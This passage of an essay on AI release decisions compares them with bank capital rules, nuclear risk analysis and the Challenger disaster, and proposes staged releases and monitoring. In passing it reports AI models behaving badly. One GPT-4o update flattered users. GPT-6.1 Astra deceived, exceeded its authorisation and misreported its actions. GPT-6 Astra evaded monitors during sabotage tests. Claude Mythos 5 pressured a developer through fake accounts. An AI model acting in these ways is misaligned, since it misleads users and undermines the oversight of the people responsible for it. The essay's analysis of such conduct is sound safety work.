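*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates what everyone should accept from what is open to dispute. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value across the set is at least as high as the alternative's. Staged release is better than delay at every probability from 0 to 10%, so nobody who accepts that range has grounds to prefer delay. Full release is better than staged release at some probabilities and worse at others, so choosing between them takes a further judgement,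 and maxmin is one way to make it.

There is also a practical reason to lean towards the top of the range. The people who estimate a harm often want the launch to go ahead, so their best guess is likely to be too low, and leaning high partly corrects for this. But that is a reason to distrust a particular estimate, and an independent estimate would be a better remedy.

The dispute affects the decision only when the best guess and the worst case fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If the best guess were 1% and the range still ran to 10%, expected value would favour full release by 70 to 58, while maxmin would still favour staged release. If the company followed maxmin, it would give up 12 units, by its own best guess, in case that guess is wrong. That could be reasonable if the harm would be hard to reverse, but the managers should know how much they are giving up.

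### How banks pay for what their models omit

Banks routinely have to deal with unmeasured risks. With a regulator's permission, a large bank can use its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. One common measure is value at risk (VaR), a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a model left out a risk, the bank would hold no capital against it. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's 2013 rules therefore required extra capital for "risks not in VaR".

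The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk* (2026) describes the successor to that system, "risks not in models", which takes effect in January 2028. It works roughly as follows:

1. The bank keeps a single inventory of its models' limitations and assumptions, including any fixed numbers that experts chose by judgement. It updates the analysis at least quarterly and makes the inventory available to senior managers and the regulator.
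2. It calculates a charge for each material risk that the models miss, using a prescribed method where there are enough data.
3. Where that method is unsuitable, it runs a stress test at least as conservative as the treatment of comparable risks in the models. The charge must be at least the loss in that test.
4. It adds the charges to its other capital requirements. It cannot assume that one omitted risk will offset another unless it has evidence and the regulator agrees.

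International banking rules take a similar approach to risks with too little trading data to model. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank must base its capital charge for these risks on a stress scenario at least as prudent as the one used for modelled risks. If it cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss.

In AI releases, a harm without a test often counts as zero. A bank that lacks data on a risk faces the highest charge, which gives it a reason to collect better data. An AI developer could adopt the same default and use the top of the range, 10%, until an independent reviewer accepts its evidence about users' judgement. This would take 100 units off full release and 20 off staged release, and a good study could reduce those deductions.

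The maximum possible loss is less suitable for AI releases. For the chatbot, using it would mean treating the harm as certain, which would leave staged release at −140. Only a trial small enough for its gains to exceed its losses could go ahead. Capital also protects depositors and other creditors by absorbing a bank's losses, whereas a reserve held by an AI company could compensate users but not restore their judgement.

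Commercial pressure affects these charges too. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) lists competitiveness and growth among the reasons for delaying the wider package of rules by a year. MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026) reported in June that the regulator was consulting on changes to how it treats activity with limited trading data. According to FIN, a financial news service, the proposals would introduce a more targeted way of identifying risks that cannot be modelled and would allow more modelling. That may make the rules more accurate, but it would also let banks avoid the harsher charge more often.

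### How nuclear regulators treat gaps in an analysis

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) to estimate how often equipment failures and human errors would combine to cause an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about risks that a PRA leaves out, and it treats known gaps differently from unknown ones.

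A plant operator who wants to change something at the plant can deal with a known gap in the assessment in three main ways. The operator can extend the assessment to cover the gap, or narrow the change to avoid it. If the assessment does not cover fires, for example, the operator can leave alone any equipment that protects against them. The third way is a bounding analysis showing that even the "worst credible outcome" would make a negligible difference to the risk. An outcome is credible if relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. An operator who does none of these convincingly can expect the regulator to reject the application.

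The AI company could narrow its update by leaving out the memory feature, if that is what people are likely to become dependent on. A bounding analysis would not help it much, because at 10% the unmeasured harm would outweigh the entire value of a full release and offset a third of the value of a staged release, which is hard to call negligible.

No analysis can bound a failure that nobody has thought of. To guard against such failures, the NRC relies partly on defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection that do not depend on predicting the failure. It describes four layers: a robust plant design, measures to prevent damage to the reactor core, containment of radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protection of the public through remote sites, shelter and evacuation. The NRC also requires safety margins and monitoring.

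Drouin and colleagues describe a use of monitoring that could suit the chatbot. Nobody has an agreed model of how relaxing certain quality requirements affects a plant's equipment, so the operator assumes that the equipment will become less reliable by a chosen factor, shows that this would add little risk, and then monitors the equipment to check that the factor is not exceeded. The AI company could likewise assume that regular users will make 5% fewer decisions on their own, decide whether it could accept that, and follow a group of users to see whether the true figure is higher. It would first need at least a rough measure of independent decisions.

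Protection also has to suit the way the harm develops. Drouin and colleagues note that posting someone to watch for fires helps with a fire that grows slowly, but is useless against a sudden, high-energy electrical fault. A chatbot that shows a helpline number during a crisis may save lives but do nothing about a gradual loss of judgement. Layers of protection around a chatbot may be less independent than those around a reactor. If the same model writes the answers and checks them, one flaw could defeat both layers.

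### Asking experts

The company still has to judge whether *p* is above 2.5%, and asking experts in a structured way is better than asking whoever is at the meeting. The company first replaces the vague question with one that can be checked against what happens, such as "After six months, will daily users make at least a fifth fewer everyday decisions on their own than similar people who do not use the chatbot?" Each expert then answers privately, giving a best guess, a range and their reasons. The experts read each other's reasons and can revise their answers before someone combines them.

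Some methods also test the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one in which experts give ranges for questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 questions, about 18 should contain the true answer. If only 10 do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 attempts.

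Expert estimates can be useful, but their record is mixed. Individual experts are often overconfident, giving ranges that miss the truth far more often than they expect. Weighting experts by their scores on test questions has usually given better answers than a simple average, though the advantage shrinks on questions not used to set the weights. Most of this evidence comes from questions that someone could eventually check. Experts get almost no feedback on slow, unprecedented social effects, so doing well on test questions about existing technology is only weak evidence that they can predict the effects of a new chatbot.

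How the company combines the answers can also decide the result. Suppose five experts put the chance at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. The average is 3.1%, which favours staged release, but the middle answer is 2%, which favours full release. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct figure for calculating expected value, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. The company should choose its method before it sees the answers, or someone will be tempted to pick the method that suits the launch date.

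An example from nuclear regulation suggests how to use an estimate that remains shaky. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, discusses how analysts estimate the danger of a fire that damages critical cables. They start with recorded fires, then multiply by their own estimates of how many would be large enough and in the wrong place. The committee called this "highly subjective" and saw it as a reason to add inspections and strict controls in those places, but did not suggest discarding the estimate. The AI company could likewise use its 3% to choose a staged release, and add protection because the figure is so uncertain.

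### Whether an invented number is worse than none

Managers may forget that a figure such as 3% began as a guess, quote it in later reports and stop looking for better evidence. Some may also take the figure too seriously, while others may dismiss it as negligible.

If the staff leave the space blank, managers who add up the other figures are in effect counting the harm as zero. Zero is also an invented number, and it is the only one in the staff's range that they have a strong reason to reject, because it would mean that the harm is impossible.

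The break-even point avoids part of this problem, because "is it more than 2.5%?" is an easier question than "what is it?" But it depends on the invented losses of 1,000 and 200. A more general version does not need a separate figure for the size of the harm. If *L* is the loss under full release, and staging the release prevents four-fifths of it, then staging saves 0.8 × *p* × *L* and costs 20 units of other value. It is worth doing when

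*p* × *L* > 25

Managers are asking whether the expected loss is more than 25, a quarter of the full release's benefit of 100. A harm that would cause a loss of 1,000 exceeds that threshold if its probability is above 2.5%, and one that would cause a loss of 400 exceeds it if its probability is above 6.25%.

The assumption that staging prevents four-fifths of the loss deserves as much scrutiny as the 3%. If people's judgement weakens so slowly that the company notices only after nearly everyone has the update, the loss under staged release might be 800 instead of 200. The break-even point would rise from 2.5% to 10%, and the best guess would then favour full release. Staging therefore works only if it is slow enough, and the company watches closely enough, for problems to show up before the next group joins.

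An invented number is better than none if people can see where it came from and what would change it. For the employee's worry, the release report could give the range, the break-even point and the names of the people who made the estimate. It should keep these separate from the test results. A single unexplained "3%" in a table of measurements would probably be worse than a sentence describing the worry, because readers couldn't tell that nobody had measured it.

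### Whether caution would block every release

A company can weigh unmeasured harms and still release, though critics may fear otherwise. In the example, staged release is worth 40 even in the worst case, while delay is worth nothing.

The objection becomes stronger as the list grows. Suppose the company finds several unmeasured harms of the same size, each with a probability between 0 and 10%. In the worst case, each takes 20 units off the value of staged release, so three would reduce it to zero and a fourth would lead maxmin to choose delay. On the best guesses, each takes off only 6 units, so delay would be better only with more than ten such harms. Adding up the worst cases assumes that every probability is at the top of its range, which becomes less believable with each added harm. A similar rule is workable for banks because an omitted risk makes trading more expensive without forbidding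 it. For a company deciding whether to release a model at all, it makes more sense to use best guesses for most harms and reserve the top of the range for the few that would be grave and hard to reverse.

The nuclear industry has had this problem. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had delayed changes that risk analysis supported, including new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and rules for digital control systems. The committee still wanted to keep defense in depth, which it thought could make up for weaknesses in risk analysis. But it wanted regulators to justify each measure as both necessary and sufficient, and to require less protection where the uncertainty was smaller. For example, fire assessments ignored smoke damage, so the committee thought regulators might justifiably require barriers to stop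 smoke from spreading.

For AI, this would mean that anyone who asks for a precaution has to name the harm it addresses, explain how it could happen, and say what evidence would allow the company to drop the precaution. The mere possibility of unknown risks would justify monitoring every release and keeping the ability to withdraw it, but not delaying a particular one.

The company should also give up only so much to find out more. If it could learn for certain whether the harm would occur, it would delay in the 3% of cases with the harm and choose full release in the other 97%. That would be worth 0.97 × 80 = 77.6 units on average, compared with 54 for releasing in stages now. A perfect study is therefore worth only 23.6 units, and a real study is worth less. If waiting for the results would lose more than that, the company should start the staged release and learn from it.

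### Unmeasured benefits

The other main objection is that benefits can also go unmeasured. The chatbot might give good advice to people who have nobody else to ask, or help an anxious person make a decision. A company that considers unmeasured harms but not unmeasured benefits will be too cautious.

In an expected-value calculation this objection is correct, and it can change the answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an unmeasured benefit worth 200 under full release and 140 under staged release. This adds 20 to the expected value of full release and 14 to that of staged release, so full release is now better, 70 to 68. Any probability above about 6.7% would reverse the original result. Maxmin handles such benefits badly because, if their probability could be zero, the worst case leaves them out, however large they might be.

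A company is less likely to overlook benefits than harms. Its product team looks for benefits and has an incentive to include them, and the benefit of 100 may already reflect some that nobody measured directly. An unmeasured benefit should therefore meet the same standard as an unmeasured harm. Someone should explain who would gain and how, and check that the total doesn't already include the benefit.

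If a staged release goes well, the remaining users receive most of the benefit a few months late, whereas people who have lost confidence in their own judgement may not easily get it back. But some benefits would be lost in a delay. If the update would persuade some users with chest pain to call an ambulance, a few of them might die before they receive it, and the company should count those deaths against waiting, even if it can only guess how many there would be.

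## Running a release so that unmeasured harms can stop it

Going by its staff's best guess, the company with the worried employee should release its larger update in stages. Staging will protect people only if somebody notices when the update starts to weaken users' judgement and has the power to stop the next stage. The eight steps below are in the order the company would take them. Experiments or arithmetic support some steps, while others are plausible but supported by little more than case histories.

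| Step | Cause of neglect it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the list of unmeasured harms before results arrive | Harms missing from the list | Partly tested: in experiments, people overlooked causes that a list left out |
| 2. Name an owner for each harm | Harms missing from the list, or slow to test | Plausible |
| 3. Describe measured and unmeasured harms in the same format | Extra weight of numbers | Tested on individuals, not in release decisions |
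| 4. Let a warning block the release until someone answers it in writing | Extra weight of numbers | Plausible, with support from the Challenger inquiry |
| 5. Let someone outside the product team delay the release | Commercial pressure | Plausible |
| 6. Release in stages and set the stopping conditions beforehand | Commercial pressure, unforeseen harms | Arithmetic shows what each stage can detect |
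| 7. Monitor the model and be ready to withdraw it | Unforeseen harms | Worked for GPT-4o's sudden fault, doubtful for slow harms |
| 8. Turn the findings into tests | Harms that are slow to test | OpenAI's scores improved after it built new tests |

None of these steps assumes that ambiguity aversion causes the neglect.

### Before the test results arrive

The company first lists the harms that its coverage audit marked as untested, poorly proxied or unquantified, before anyone sees the new model's scores. Staff can add a harm later, but anyone who removes one has to give a written reason. Otherwise a manager who has seen good scores could decide that a harm is too vague to list. Making the list takes a few days if the audit already exists. The list is of little use if the team copies it from the previous release or makes it so long that nobody reads it.

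Each harm then gets an owner, who collects evidence, says what the earliest signs would be, and speaks about the harm at the release meeting. The owner does not have to measure the harm. In April 2025, for example, an owner could have brought OpenAI's research on emotional reliance into its release process. If each harm takes half a day a week, ten harms require one full-time employee. An owner who is junior, or whose bonus depends on the launch date, may do very little, and colleagues may stop looking for the harm because it is somebody else's job.

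The release report should describe every harm in the same way, so that no harm gains weight just from having a number, as features did in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. Two rows of the company's report might look like this:

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Evidence | What would change this view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice about medicines | Unlikely in any one conversation | Could cause serious injury | Strong: a test with 4,000 questions | More errors about rare drugs |
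| Weaker judgement among daily users | Unlikely, but nobody can rule it out | Could affect many people for years | Weak: staff estimates | Users who say they can no longer decide alone |

The scores and ranges go in an appendix, because readers need them to compare a harm with its break-even point. Words are less precise, since "unlikely" can mean 2% to one reader and 20% to another. A shared format can make a hunch look as solid as a test result, so the evidence needs its own column.

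### Letting a warning block the release

Anyone who has used the model can submit a written warning that says who might get hurt and how. The company then holds the release until a named person explains in writing what the company checked and why it thinks the release is acceptable. Neither that person nor the one who raised the warning has to prove whether the harm is real. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when people who raise a warning are expected to prove it.

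The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986 because a seal failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. All seven crew members died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints had never flown below 53°F (12°C). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from most of the people involved.

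When someone on a teleconference asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he replied that he couldn't, because he had no data to do it with. He had been trying since October to get measurements of how well cold seals spring back into shape. But he had seen jet-black grease between the seals after the coldest flight, a sign that hot gas had got past one of them, and less of it after a flight at 75°F.

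George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, another Marshall manager, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for half an hour, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After that discussion, Thiokol recommended launching, although it admitted that the data were inconclusive.

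Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff were trying to show that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that any proof the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them did not. Nobody can prove in advance that a harm will happen if it happens only some of the time. Because the data were inconclusive, the launch depended on which side had to provide the proof.

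Lund also said that the engineers had been "concerned with the unknown" and that Marshall had rejected this as a reason. Ambiguity aversion would predict the engineers' caution. Their caution had little effect because others at the meeting treated unknown odds as a weakness in their argument.

The episode also suggests two additions to a company's rule. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol effectively had a veto, which it gave up under pressure from its customer. The authority to block a release should therefore belong to someone who does not depend on the people who want the release. NASA also had a written answer, because Hardy asked Thiokol to fax its new recommendation, but the officials at the top of the launch chain never heard about the engineers' objections. Mulloy did not tell them because no launch criterion covered the temperature of the joint,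 so he thought the matter belonged at his own level. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. At the AI company, the original warning should reach the person who approves the release, along with the answer and a note from the employee on whether the answer is convincing.

The witnesses testified after a disaster, when they had reputations to protect, and similar objections before successful flights would have been less well documented. The engineers' case also had a weakness, because hot gas had escaped on a warm flight too. Mulloy was right that the night before a launch is a bad time to create a rule, which is a good reason for the AI company to write its list and stopping conditions early.

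A blocking rule will sometimes delay harmless updates. If staff submit 20 warnings a year and each takes two days to answer, the company loses up to 40 days. The company could judge whether the delay is worthwhile by recording how often warnings turn out to be right. It also needs a lighter response for when testers feel uneasy but can't explain why, as OpenAI's testers did about the GPT-4o update. If several testers separately report this, the company could spend two more days looking for the reason before it decides whether to block the update.

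Written answers can also become routine. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of damage to the seals, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row without the top officials knowing. Anyone at the AI company who accepts the same unresolved warning for a second release should therefore need approval from someone more senior.

Employees may keep their worries to themselves if speaking up could hurt their careers. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported such fears at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and since February 2026 employees can also ask informally whether something might be a violation. But a release can comply with every rule and still cause an unlisted harm, so a company also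 needs a channel for warnings about such harms.

### Who can delay a release

The company should give one person outside the product team the authority to delay a release for a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, without anyone's permission. That person's pay should not depend on launches or on how many people use the product. When that time is up, the chief executive can overrule the delay, but only in writing.

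A reviewer who gets blamed for harms but never for lost benefits will tend to delay releases too often, and the time limit reduces the damage from those delays. Delaying too rarely is probably the more common failure. A reviewer who sees the model only in the last week, or who expects to need a job on the product team later, may never use the authority.

Advisers who cannot stop a release offer much weaker protection, as OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT shows. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced eight specialists who would advise the company on healthy interactions with AI, while OpenAI remained accountable for its decisions. In January 2026, the advisers warned that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*,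 they were unanimous, and OpenAI continued the work anyway.

OpenAI later delayed the launch, and NDTV reported that the delay followed the advisers' concerns, internal debate and unresolved technical problems. One of those problems was that the system for estimating users' ages had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and so would have let them in. The advisers may have influenced the decision, but it is impossible to tell whether their warning would have been enough to delay the launch without the measured error rate in the age check.

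### What OpenAI did after its promise of May 2025

By then, OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update and said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when trials with users looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an extra trial with volunteers.

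The tests for sycophancy came within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model in August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

Tests for emotional dependence took longer. In the same report, OpenAI said that dependence was particularly hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare, and that the company was still working on reliable tests. It launched GPT-5 without them. It did apply its biological safeguards to the reasoning version of GPT-5, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Biological weapons, unlike dependence, already had a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.

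The missing tests arrived in October. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to the default model, and then ran the new tests on both the old version and the new one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that did not break the company's rules:

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
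| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Users who intend to harm themselves (existing test) | 87.4% | 93.3% |

The August model had therefore been in use for weeks while failing nearly three-quarters of the hardest mental health cases. Those failures are not typical of ordinary conversations, because OpenAI built the tests around situations that its existing models handled badly. This also exaggerates the improvement a little, since almost any other model will do better on cases chosen because one model failed them. But a rise of 65 percentage points is probably too large for this to explain most of it.

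OpenAI then said it would include both subjects in its standard safety tests for future releases, and in November it confirmed that they were part of the review before launch. OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on the mental health test, but launched it anyway. Launching it may have been reasonable, since it still did better than the August version and early data from real use suggested a slight improvement, though with low statistical confidence. In December, according to Mashable (2025), GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1 on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a separate emotional reliance test for users under 18.

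OpenAI has kept its promise to build tests, but it is much harder to find a launch that it blocked because of a qualitative warning. The best-known candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had been due out in October, and that OpenAI found it too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions.

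But OpenAI had scores for both problems. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. The timing may have mattered too. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were about to meet the president, so a launch would have been unusually awkward. The case shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over a model's behaviour, which it did not do in April 2025, but it doesn't show that OpenAI will do so without evaluation scores.

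OpenAI's 2019 decision on GPT-2, an early language model, comes closer. That February, it held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in steps, and the full model in November. The fear rested more on judgement than on measurement, but GPT-2 was a research project that earned no money, so OpenAI lost little by delaying it. Developers may also have cancelled launches over qualitative warnings without telling anyone.

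### What a trial with users can detect

If the AI company approves the update at the release meeting, a small group of users gets it first. How much the company learns from them depends on the size of the group, the length of the trial and how often the harm occurs.

Suppose the update causes one serious case, such as a breakdown, in every 10,000 user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using the chatbot for one week. If cases occur independently, the chance that a trial of *N* user-weeks includes at least one is

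1 − e^(−*N* ÷ 10,000)

With 2,000 users over two weeks, *N* is 4,000 and the chance of seeing at least one case is 33%, so about two in three such trials would end without one. If the company took the absence of cases as proof of safety and released the update to 800 million people, it could expect 80,000 cases a week.

Someone must also recognise each case. A user may stop logging in, or describe the breakdown to a doctor rather than to the chatbot. The last column gives the results if staff recognise one case in five.

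| Trial | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | Chance that staff recognise at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 users for two weeks | 0.4 | 33% | 8% |
| 15,000 users for two weeks | 3 | 95% | 45% |
| 50,000 users for two weeks | 10 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

Even ten cases may be hard to attribute to the update, because people also have breakdowns for other reasons. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group of 50,000 would include about 35 such people even if the update did no harm. A comparison group of the same size would also have about 35, but chance could easily move either figure by six, so a result of 45 against 35 would be weak evidence that the update did harm. The company may learn more from reading the conversations behind each case, to see what the chatbot contributed, than from comparing the totals.

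The company has to decide before the trial how many cases will stop it, because afterwards a manager can explain away almost any single case. The choice involves a trade-off. Suppose the company could accept a rate of one case per 100,000 user-weeks but not one per 10,000. For the trial with 50,000 users, the chances are:

| Stop the release after | Chance of stopping an update that causes 1 case per 10,000 | Chance of stopping an update that causes 1 case per 100,000 |
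|---|---|---|
| 1 recognised case | 86% | 18% |
| 2 recognised cases | 59% | 2% |
| 3 recognised cases | 32% | 0.1% |

Stopping here means pausing to investigate. A pause of a week or two has little downside, so the company should probably pause at the first recognised case. It should also pause if a stage fails to produce the information it was meant to produce. For instance, if the owner of a harm could not get the data, the company should not continue just because users have reported nothing.

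A larger trial does not help if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update mainly measured what users liked, so adding users would only have made the same result more precise. A volunteer trial has a similar weakness, because people who sign up to try a new chatbot are probably more enthusiastic than most and may be less likely to complain.

Releasing in stages takes longer, and the earliest users bear the risk for everyone else. In this example, about ten people in the large trial would suffer serious harm. That is far fewer than 80,000 a week, but the company should tell participants what it is worried about and give them an easy way to leave. Stages can also take place inside a company. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and restricted it for an initial period before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

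### Monitoring, and where correction comes too late

Monitoring continues after the last stage. According to OpenAI, measurements of real use can detect changes in how people behave with a model, while its stored tests focus on conversations close to the worst case. A company needs both, because a model can do well on difficult test conversations and still change people's everyday use of it.

For agents that use tools, OpenAI runs monitors that alert staff, who can stop the work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* calls the extra computing this requires "a substantial permanent tax on inference" (running the model). OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. Monitoring private conversations also takes away some of users' privacy, and people who know that staff may read their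 messages might say less about the problems the company is looking for.

The company should rehearse withdrawing a model before it needs to. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, even though the new version's flattery was an obvious fault. The withdrawal plan should also cover people who have become attached to the chatbot.

**Slow harms** can go undetected despite all of this. If people's judgement weakens over six months, a two-week trial will miss it however many take part. OpenAI describes recognising risks that become clear only over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge", and its work on the problem has so far concentrated on self-harm and harm to others.

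The best remedy is to withhold the update from a randomly chosen group for six months and then compare the two groups. Suppose half of the people without the update make their next large purchase without consulting the chatbot, and the update lowers that to 47.5%. A common rule of thumb puts the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.025² = 6,400

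A large company can easily find 12,800 users, but it cannot shorten the six months. If it starts with 1% of its users and doubles that share every two weeks, everyone will have the update in about 14 weeks, long before the results arrive. It would have to limit the update to a small share of users until then, or accept that any bad result will come after most people have used it, when withdrawing it might not restore their judgement.

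**Harms to people who are not users** are missing from the product's data. For example, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer who was not its user. A company can let outsiders report harm and can follow news and incident databases, but many of the people harmed will not know that an AI model was involved, or which one.

**Downloadable weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, it can't recall them, and people can run copies where nobody monitors them and train the safeguards away. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore run the earlier stages as an online service, which it can switch off, and answer the warnings about the model before publication. For a harm that develops slowly, this may mean waiting for the six-month comparison.

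### Turning the findings into tests

The last step is to build a test for any harm that a trial or an incident reveals, as OpenAI did for sycophancy and emotional reliance. Ease of testing then becomes a reason to check for that harm in later releases, because repeating a test takes much less work than inventing one.

But developers may start to train for the score, and a proxy usually becomes less reliable when people optimize for it directly. OpenAI openly trained GPT-5 this way, scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. If the scoring missed a subtle form of flattery, the model could have learned to flatter that way.

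The fall in GPT-5's sycophancy toward real users is a good sign, because they were not following a script. It would be less reassuring if the same kind of automated judge scored both the training answers and the real ones, since it would miss the same flattery in both. On balance the test probably helped, because the alternative was the process that had released the GPT-4o update.

A measure of independent judgement would be easier to distort. Suppose the AI company counts how often users make a decision without asking the chatbot for a recommendation. The product team could raise the figure by having the chatbot end each answer with "but what do you think?" or refuse to give advice. Neither change would necessarily make anyone better at deciding, and the second would remove much of the benefit of the update.

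Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford raised a similar concern about GPT-6.1 Astra in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. OpenAI tried to provide such evidence for a different problem in GPT-6 Astra, its susceptibility to manipulation. In one set of tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

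The company can do the same with the employee's worry. One team can use part of the new test for training, while another keeps the rest secret and replaces it regularly. People who don't know the scores can read a sample of real conversations. Once the test exists, the company should change the harm's mark on the list of unmeasured harms from "unquantified" to "poorly proxied". The harm should stay on the list until a study that follows users for months shows that the score tracks what happens to them.
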